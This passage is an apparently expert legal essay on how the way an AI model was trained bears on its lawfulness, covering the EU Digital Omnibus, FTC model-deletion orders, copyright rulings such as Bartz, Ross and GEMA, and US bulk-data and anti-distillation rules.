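The EU may soon make it easier to train lawfully on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) explains that a new Article 88c would state that developing and operating an AI system can be a legitimate interest under the GDPR. In April 2026 Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, rejected the article. But the Council's final position, agreed on 21 October 2026, brings it back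 as Article 88bis.

That position is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and only then can the two negotiate a final text. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The existing GDPR rules therefore still applied in December 2026.

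Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor considered a special provision unnecessary, because developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases (EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*). Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the companies' interests would generally prevail and that the article's safeguards merely repeat existing duties. Even if the article changed little, it would make it harder to argue that a model is unlawful merely because its developer trained it on personal data without consent.

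The Council's text also has a narrower exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a training set by accident. According to Cornelißen, a company that finds such data would have to delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Part of the rule would then concern the model's behaviour, which an inspector can check by querying the model.

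Another new article would make the legal status of a file depend on who holds it. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the codes. Two developers could therefore train on the same file and only one would need a legal basis. An investigator would have to find out whether each developer had other information that could identify those people.

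### The FTC's deletion orders

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, although a national security rule restricts transfers of bulk personal data to certain countries. The FTC instead relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices and on a statute protecting children's data. Its deletion orders don't depend on whether a model retains any personal data.

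In the Cambridge Analytica case, people who took a personality quiz on Facebook were promised that it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook IDs and data about their friends. The company had filed for bankruptcy before the 2019 order, so the order did more to set a precedent than to remove a product from the market.

The FTC's order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, followed in May 2021 (Hutson and Winters, 2022, *America's Next “Stop Model!”*). The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The order required Everalbum to delete the retained photos, the numerical descriptions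 of faces it had made without consent, and any model it had developed even partly from users' biometric information.

In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The agency alleged that they had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms they had built even partly from that data.

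The FTC has since used the remedy in other kinds of cases. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. In 2024 it required Avast, a security software firm that had sold its users' browsing histories, to delete the algorithms its subsidiary had derived from those histories.

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was about how the company used face recognition in its stores more than how it obtained the data. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly matched thousands of customers to people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting and other crimes, and did so more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order banned Rite Aid from using such technology for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to tell third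 parties that had received the images to do the same.

Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid each had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. A company can honestly make such a statement only if it knows which data it trained each model on. Deleting a whole model at least avoids the harder problem of checking whether a model still in use has lost the influence of certain data.

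The FTC's wording can lead to the opposite result from the EDPB's opinion. Suppose the Harbour leases were among ten million, and the software company can show that nobody could recover a tenant's details from the model. Under the opinion, a landlord may use the model, although the company could still face a penalty for the training. Under an order with the FTC's usual wording, the company would have to destroy the model because it was built using the leases.

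### The argument over deletion

The main argument for deleting the model is that deleting only the data lets the wrongdoer keep what it wanted the data for. If erasing the data is the only sanction, a company could profit from training unlawfully even if it is caught. An article in Lawfare about social media platforms argues more generally that courts should take away wrongful profits because misconduct will continue as long as it is profitable. It adds that a court can do this without measuring the harm precisely. That is useful in privacy cases, where each person's loss is hard to value.

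Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion can deter wrongdoing but objects that it can be grossly disproportionate. Suppose one company spends $100 million on a language model, and a thousand unlawful records end up in its dataset of a billion. Another spends $1 million on a face recognition model trained entirely on stolen photos. Deletion costs the first company a hundred times as much, although its wrong was smaller and the records probably added almost nothing to the model. *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), an early version of the argument, gives the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as a case in which deletion would probably be disproportionate. Wilf-Townsend argues that courts should consider how culpable the defendant was, how much hardship deletion would cause, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

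A defender of the strict rule could reply that it is much easier to apply. The FTC only has to show that the developer used the data, whereas a proportionality test also requires evidence of how much the data contributed to the model, and the developer holds most of that evidence. This is a serious problem, but a court could solve it by making the developer prove that the contribution was small. The developer has the data and the code, and could retrain a smaller model without the disputed records to estimate their effect. If it has not kept the necessary records, their absence would count against it.

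Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, also points out that many companies may contribute to one AI system. One collects the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it, and thousands of businesses may build products on the result. Deleting the original model can hurt all of those businesses, while the company that collected the data unlawfully may already have been paid and lose nothing. An order against a single user, on the other hand, can be too narrow. Rite Aid got its face recognition technology from outside vendors, who could go on selling it to other shops.

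Lee also distinguishes between deleting a model because of how a company built it and deleting it because of how the company used it. The first resembles confiscating wrongful gains, and the second is more like a product recall. A recall makes sense if the product is dangerous wherever it is used, but less sense if the harm came from one retailer's poor cameras and untrained staff, which were among the FTC's complaints about Rite Aid.

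Deletion can be justified even if it harms innocent customers, since product recalls also take goods away from people who did nothing wrong. A court can give customers time to switch, and customers can demand contract terms that compensate them. The case for deletion is strongest when a model still reveals people's data, or when its developer built it mostly from data it had no right to use, as in the face recognition example. Where a few unlawful records have left no trace in a large model, a fine or the surrender of profits would usually deter the developer with less harm to everyone else.

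## Copyright: unlawful copies, lawful training and the status of the model

Copyright protects the wording of a text or the look of a picture, but not the facts or ideas in it. Harbour Homes could not use copyright to keep its rents out of a pricing model, though it might own the copyright in an unusual clause of its leases. Copyright owners control who may copy their works, and a developer training a model copies each file many times by downloading it, storing it, breaking it into tokens and repeatedly loading it into memory. In the United States, each of these copies infringes unless the owner has licensed it or the law excuses it, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). A developer that infringes in good faith is still liable, although its state of mind can affect the damages.

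Download records can often settle whether the developer got its copy lawfully. Whether it was lawful to train on that copy depends mostly on what the model is for and whether it competes with the copied work. To decide whether the finished model is itself an infringing copy, somebody has to find out what the weights retain.

American courts usually decide the first two under fair use, a defence with four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. A use that gives the material a new purpose or character is "transformative", which favours the defendant.

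### The pirated library in *Bartz*

In 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had built a permanent library of books by downloading more than seven million copies from pirate sites and by buying and scanning printed books. It then used books from the library to train its models.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copy separately. He held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. Downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and buying some of the same titles later did not excuse it.

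Lawyers differ on whether the ruling permits training on a pirated file. Chambers describes it as covering lawfully acquired books. But Alsup did not limit his conclusion about training to those books, and he sent only the pirated library copies to trial. If his conclusion also covers pirated books, Anthropic infringed when it downloaded and kept a pirated novel, but not when it trained Claude on it.

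The remaining case concerned the files Anthropic had downloaded. Alsup certified a class action covering books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, provided that each book had a standard book number and a timely copyright registration. The parties could identify these books by comparing catalogues of the downloads with registration records, without testing Claude.

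More than 482,000 books qualified. American law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 without proving any loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic faced a minimum of about $360 million and a theoretical maximum of more than $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by then.

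The settlement agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, and any copies made from them, except for what it must preserve for other legal proceedings. Anthropic does not have to delete or retrain any model. An FTC order with the usual wording would have covered every model built even partly from the files. The exception matters because the files are also evidence. The agreement settles past claims about the listed books, including claims about training, but not claims about Claude's outputs. An author who brings a claim about outputs may need to show that Anthropic had the book.

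Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning. Chambers reports that the outcome has encouraged other plaintiffs to focus on where developers got their copies. That focus makes sense legally, and it also makes sense as a matter of evidence, because a download leaves records that are easier to interpret than a model's weights.

### Competing with the original: *Kadrey* and *Ross*

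Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal district. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites, to train its Llama models. Alsup had treated the downloading as a separate wrong, but Chhabria judged it by its ultimate purpose, training. The same kind of download can therefore be infringing or fair, depending on whether a judge looks at the library itself or at what the developer meant to do with it.

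Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the thirteen authors had presented no meaningful evidence of harm to their market. He thought a model might flood the market with competing books and so reduce demand for the originals, even if it never repeated a sentence from them. He expected this argument to defeat fair use in many cases. The argument would be hard to prove for one book, though, because a model trained on millions of books would compete with a given novel almost as well if that novel had been left out.

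*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned a much simpler system. Ross, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a rival service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Unlike the opinions, the headnotes are not in the public domain.

A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

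The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first refused to decide fair use without a trial (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). He later admitted he had been wrong and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025). The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed that decision on 29 September 2026. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them did not qualify as fair use (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*).

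Thomson Reuters proved inclusion using the memos. A question in a memo might resemble a headnote only because both paraphrase the same opinion, but an expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes whose matching questions were close to the headnote and very different from the opinion. Bibas checked them one by one and concluded that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. This comparison was possible because the memos had survived. Querying the search engine could not have revealed the copying, because it returned only passages from opinions, not headnotes.

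Ross argued that using the headnotes for training was different from publishing them. The court saw training as only an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

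Reactions were divided. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to knowledge, objected that the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, concluded that the court's fair use analysis should worry defendants in generative AI cases (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The court noted that Ross's system was not generative, meaning that it created no new text, but lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

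The same court had ruled the other way in April 2026 in a case that did not involve AI training. UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, had copied privately written technical standards. The court found the copying transformative and upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction. Robertson (2026) thought the decision might help AI developers but would not be easy for them to apply (*US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*).

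*Ross* is at least good authority that training is not transformative merely because it is training. How far it reaches will depend on how courts define competition for a chatbot that can write legal summaries, novels and recipes. The same model might infringe the headnotes it was trained on but not the novels. Copyright owners also want courts to count lost licence fees as market harm. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had damaged an emerging market for AI training data, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* recounts. Bibas accepted this argument, but Alsup and Chhabria rejected it. Chhabria objected that it is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission.

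### The European opt-out

The EU has no general fair use defence, but Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and correlations. The miner must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have reserved the right to mine it. For material on the public web, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of.

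Under the first condition, whether training was lawful depends partly on where the copy came from. A pirated file would presumably fail the lawful access test, so a European court could hardly do as Alsup did and condemn a pirated download but approve the training.

The second makes the date of copying important. Suppose a news site adds an opt-out on 10 March. A developer that copied an article on 1 March can rely on the exception, but a rival that copied the same article on 20 March cannot. Both copies have the same text and the same effects on the weights, so an investigator would need the crawl date and an archived copy of the site's settings.

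The wording of an opt-out can be disputed too. In *Kneschke v. LAION*, a photographer sued the non-profit group behind a large dataset of image links and captions, which had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. LAION won in Hamburg in 2024 under the research exception, although Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the judgment as confirming that developers must strictly respect machine-readable opt-outs. LAION won again on appeal in December 2025, when the higher court held that software could not reliably have read the agency's prohibition in 2021. The same wording might count as machine-readable today because language models can understand it.

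Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of openly released models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one. A separate disclosure rule requires providers to publish a summary of training data.

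Copyright is territorial, so copying in Virginia does not infringe a German copyright. Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless states that anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

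That claim has less force than it appears to, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a company that trains entirely in Virginia can argue that EU copyright law does not regulate what it does there. The counterargument is that the EU may set conditions for selling in its market, including respect for European opt-outs everywhere. This argument seems stronger, because otherwise a provider could avoid the duty by renting computers abroad. Even so, it only makes the provider answerable to the European Commission for having an inadequate policy. It doesn't make the American copying an infringement or give the author of a scraped article a claim for damages.

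It is also easier to prove that a provider has a policy than that the provider follows it. An official can read the policy and check whether the provider's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should avoid. Neither check shows whether an article whose owner had opted out entered the training set through someone else's dataset.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

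Two European judgments from November 2025 appear to conflict on the legal status of the model. On 4 November, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London rejected the claim that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics.

Getty originally claimed that Stability AI infringed copyright by training the model, but dropped this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It relied instead on British law about imports, which treats an article made abroad as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have been infringement, and prohibits importing or distributing such an article commercially. The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, as a set of weights is, but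 held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Getty did not contend that the weights stored its pictures.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had stronger facts when it sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and ChatGPT produced them largely intact in response to simple requests. The Munich court compared the training texts with the outputs and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. EU law prohibits reproduction "by any means and in any form", and people could make the lyrics perceptible again with a technical aid. The court therefore thought it irrelevant that the model held them only as probabilities spread across its parameters.

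OpenAI invoked the exception for text and data mining. The court held that this exception covers the copies a developer makes to analyse texts, such as when assembling a dataset. It does not cover a complete lyric that remains in the finished model, because the analysis does not require that copy and the copy competes with the songwriter's own use of the lyric. A developer can therefore respect every opt-out and still produce an infringing model if the model memorises too much.

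The two courts' reasoning differed less than their outcomes. The London court decided that a model that stores no copy of a work is not itself a copy, however the developer made it. The Munich court decided that a model contains a copy of a lyric if users can easily retrieve the lyric from it. The result therefore depends on evidence about each work, and GEMA proved its case for only nine of the songs in the training data. Tests that measure how much of a book a model has memorised could supply such evidence on a larger scale.

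Getty's permission to appeal covers the meaning of "infringing copy", and the Munich decision was also open to appeal, before a higher German court.

In *Like Company v. Google*, a news publisher sued in Hungary after Google's chatbot summarised one of its online articles. In 2025 the Hungarian court referred some of the same issues to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked whether training a chatbot on such material is reproduction, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when an answer repeats part of a publisher's text. The Court's interpretation binds judges in Munich but not in London. The questions concern training and outputs more directly than the status of stored weights, so an answer could leave part of the disagreement unresolved.

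Under US copyright law, a copy must be fixed in a stable medium, and people must be able to perceive the work in it, either directly or with a machine. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a model's weights meet both conditions. They say the weights are stable files, and the second condition is met if anyone can reconstruct the work by any technical means, even if an ordinary user can't get it through a chat window. They cite *Micro Star v. FormGen*, a 1998 case about files containing new levels for a computer game. The Ninth Circuit found that the files probably infringed even though they held no artwork, only instructions for displaying the game's own.

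This is convincing for output filters, which leave the weights unchanged, but less so for unlearning. If unlearning makes the text impossible to recover by any means, the model fails the second condition and is no longer a copy. The comparison with *Micro Star* is also limited, because a level file displays the same scene every time, whereas a model can reproduce only the works it has memorised.

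### What a court can destroy under section 503

The answer to the third question also affects whether an American court can order a company to destroy a model. Under section 503 of the Copyright Act, a court may impound allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending, along with the equipment for reproducing them and records of how the defendant made or received them. In a final judgment, it may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies that the defendant made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and of plates, moulds, tapes and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies.

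Pirated book files are plainly covered. A model could be covered either as a copy itself or, like a printing plate, as an article for producing copies. Both arguments depend on what the model can reproduce. If GEMA had brought its lyrics case in the United States and the fair use defense had failed, GEMA could have made either one.

A remedy against Ross's search engine would be harder to obtain. The appeals court has held that using the headnotes to train it was unlawful, but the engine returned only passages from public court opinions. On a plain reading, section 503 would let a court order the destruction of the training memos, which copied the headnotes, but not the engine. Thomson Reuters would have to rely on section 502, which allows injunctions to prevent or restrain infringement, and persuade the court that continuing to run the engine was itself part of the infringement.

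Section 503 is therefore narrower than the FTC's usual wording. It is also discretionary, since "may" lets a judge refuse and "other reasonable disposition" allows a lesser remedy than destruction, such as retraining. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under this section, which Wilf-Townsend considers probably disproportionate.

### A proposal to treat later models as tainted

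None of these remedies clearly applies to a second model trained on the first one's outputs. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that developers could exploit this through what they call "copyright laundering". A company could train a model on copyrighted books, filter its outputs to remove recognisable passages, and use the rest to train a second model, which might then produce data for a third. An author who suspects that the third model derives from their book would have to show what was in the original dataset and trace it through two more rounds of training.

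The article's solution, called AI-FOPT, borrows from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine in American criminal procedure. Courts generally exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search, but admit it if the police also had an independent, lawful source. Under AI-FOPT, once a court had ruled that a developer trained a model unlawfully, any later model "principally derived" from that model's outputs or distilled weights would be presumed tainted. The later developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its model had an independent and lawful lineage, or that it had fixed the problem, for example through verifiable unlearning. Otherwise, commercial use of the later model would be unlawful even if no output resembled the author's work.

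No statute requires this, and the article presents it as something judges could adopt on their own. The article describes a real problem, and requiring a prior ruling protects developers from mere suspicion, but the proposal goes too far in several ways.

The article counts a model as a poisonous tree if the developer either used the works unfairly or obtained them unlawfully. That merges two questions that Alsup separated in *Bartz*. Anthropic may go on selling Claude after paying for its pirated library. If the case had ended in a judgment against Anthropic over the library, a company that trained a small model on Claude's outputs might have had to prove under the article's test that its model was clean, even though Alsup had found the training of Claude itself to be fair.

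The facts of *Ross* show a different problem. Ross's search engine would be a poisonous tree because the court found its training unfair, yet the engine returned only public-domain text. A company that trained a model mainly on those results would face a presumption of taint, even though anybody may copy the passages. The model might have learned from Westlaw's editors which passages answer which questions, but copyright does not protect that kind of knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge an older warning from the legal scholar Mark Lemley that a strict version of the doctrine in intellectual property law could penalise valuable products that do not infringe. They believe that their limits reduce this risk, but the limits would not help in this example.

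"Principally derived" is also hard to measure across generations of models. The article would look at what share of the later model's training data came from the earlier model and whether that data gave the later model a core capability. Suppose 60% of a second model's training data came from the first model, and 60% of a third model's from the second. If a court judges each step separately, the taint passes to the third model and could continue indefinitely. If it multiplies the shares, only 36% of the third model's data traces back to the first, and the taint may have ended. Neither figure measures how much of the author's expression survived.

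The main justification for moving the burden is that the later developer has easy access to the evidence. This is true of a company that trains a series of its own models, but not of a start-up that bought a synthetic dataset from a broker or adapted a free model whose maker published no training records. The start-up can prove what it did, but not what happened two models earlier. It would be in much the same position as a landlord under S. 232 who must answer for a vendor's data.

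Once a court has found that a developer trained a model unlawfully, a narrower rule could require a later developer that relied heavily on that model's outputs to produce its own training records. If the later developer had destroyed those records or refused to hand them over, the court could presume that the author's work had influenced the later model. The author would still have to prove that the later model contains or produces protected expression. This rule would deal with missing records without making a model unlawful solely because it learned from an unlawfully trained one, but it would still require a reliable way to tell that one model learned from another.

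## Export control and national security: models trained on controlled data or on other models

Some national security rules also depend on how a developer trained a model. A US rule already restricts foreign access to a chatbot that could reveal the sensitive data it was trained on, and two bills in Congress would punish foreign companies for training models on an American model's outputs. An earlier export rule, which the US government withdrew before companies had to comply, was based on how much computing power developers used for training.

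### Chatbots that can reveal bulk health data

Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and several other "countries of concern", and to "covered persons", such as companies based there. The restrictions apply to bulk data, which for health data means records of more than 10,000 people, even with the names removed. American companies may not "knowingly" sell such data to a covered person or license access to it, and "knowingly" includes cases where a company reasonably should have known what it was doing.

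Example 1 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) applies the prohibition to an AI chatbot. The American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains the chatbot on bulk health data about Americans. The chatbot can disclose that data in response to queries, though this is not its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The rule prohibits the sale to the parent because the subsidiary knows or should know that a subscriber could obtain the data, even though the licence does not mention this.

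Training on the data is not enough to trigger the prohibition, because in the example, licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give anyone access to its training data. The training data must include real records, the chatbot must be able to reveal them, and the subsidiary must have had a way of knowing that it could. If the subsidiary trained the chatbot on 20,000 patients' records but nobody can extract them, subscribing gives the parent no access to them. If the chatbot invents realistic patients and was never trained on real ones, there are no records to disclose. If it reveals real records only in response to an obscure prompt that no reasonable company would have found, the subsidiary can argue that it had no way of knowing.

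That last argument is weaker now that extraction is a well-known risk. A company that trains on patient records without testing for leaks will struggle to show that it could not have known, and one that tests and finds leaks has actual knowledge.

The amount of data the chatbot retains may also matter. If it can reveal only a dozen of the 20,000 records, a subscription arguably does not give access to *bulk* data. An investigator applying Example 1 may therefore have to estimate how much the chatbot can reveal, which is harder than finding a single leak. The EDPB's opinion is stricter, since one person's recoverable data can stop a model from being anonymous.

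The subsidiary may still train the chatbot and sell it to Americans. A reliable output filter might also make the parent's subscription lawful, but it would not make a transfer of the weights lawful.

### What counts as a "model extraction attack"

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is common in the industry. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). The U.S. Congress is considering two bills aimed at foreign companies that distill models without permission: the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) and the Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252).

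Both bills define a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights private and controls access to it, and the owner must be American. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or limits on which countries may use the model.
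- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Two foreign companies could ask an American chatbot the same 50,000 questions, train on the answers, and end up with models that have identical weights. If one had the owner's permission and the other broke the terms of use, only the second would have carried out an attack.

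Officials may infer the purpose of the extraction from "the totality of circumstances". The bills list the volume, pattern, coordination and timing of the activity, a focus on specific capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with the development timeline of another model. Almost all of this evidence would come from the American company's logs. Officials would not have to examine the foreign company's model or run technical tests for distillation, though such tests could support a finding.

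The bills would not strictly require proof of training either. A company that collected millions of answers to train on, then dropped the project, would still meet the definition. A company that trained on answers somebody else had collected and posted online might not, because it extracted nothing itself. The bills, like the *Bartz* ruling on pirated books, therefore focus largely on how a company got its data.

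The listed circumstances can also have innocent explanations. A foreign bank about to launch its own chatbot might send an American one 100,000 test questions from several accounts to compare the two. The volume, coordination and timing would look suspicious. But the bills allow officials to infer only the purpose from these circumstances, so they would still need evidence that the bank evaded a control, used false credentials or broke the terms.

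Both bills cover any foreign person who carries out an attack, not just those in China and Russia, so they could apply to a start-up in Paris. xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models would fall outside both bills because xAI is an American company.

### Lists and sanctions

Both bills would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify attackers and the foreign suppliers of fraudulent accounts. The department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. It could not publish an American company's confidential information without that company's permission, so a company on the list might never see the logs behind the accusation. Neither bill sets a standard of proof for these findings.

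The heavier penalties are export restrictions and financial sanctions. Exporters need a licence to send goods or technology covered by US export rules to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Under the House bill, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add an attacker to the list, and the President "may" freeze its property in the United States. The Senate bill uses "shall" for both penalties. The President could waive either penalty, but only after certifying to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest.

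The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the House bill from June, requires the committee to vote on companies that officials identify after completing their first assessment. Read literally, this exempts companies named in the first assessment from the vote, probably unintentionally, although the President could still sanction them.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports the optional sanctions in the House bill. If the President can delay sanctions, or drop them when a company stops its campaign, the government can use the threat of sanctions to bargain. This is a good reason to prefer the House version, though the Senate's waiver would preserve some of that leverage.

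Both bills penalise a company that distils an American model, but neither makes it illegal to run the resulting model. Sanctions could still affect the model's users. Just Security notes that they would disrupt payments and hosting arrangements, and raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese models with openly released weights. Because the penalties apply to the company, they would also cover its dealings in models it trained without distillation, but not a second Chinese company that learned from the distilled model's published weights. Mukherjee and Chang's proposal to treat later models as tainted would try to trace the American model's outputs from one model to the next.

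In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". It estimates that the reports and information sharing would need the equivalent of five full-time staff and cost $35 million through 2031.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues introduced S. 5252 on 5 August, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. Like the pricing bill S. 232, both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

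The annual defence bill offered a quicker route, because Congress passes one every year and often attaches other measures to it. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the distillation bill to it. However, the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, lists a Huizenga amendment about military technology for Australia and Britain instead. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

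*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were adding three export control measures aimed at China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) names them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concern chips and chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and cosponsors the BLADE Act, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Lawmakers had yet to release the final text, so they could still add a distillation provision.

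The executive branch has so far issued warnings and promises. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with companies and to "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable, but didn't name any. In July a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Three federal security agencies issued a warning in September (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

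None of these steps imposed a penalty. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to put the Chinese labs on the Entity List. Another bipartisan bill would have the government's standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Computing power as an alternative trigger

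The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, unless the weights were openly published. It made exceptions for companies based in allied countries. It also covered models above the threshold that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

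This rule did not depend on the contents of the training data, so the evidence would have been much easier to find. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, would have needed about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. To reach the threshold in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. An inspector could estimate the total from the purchase records and electricity bills for a project of that size, without reading any of the training data.

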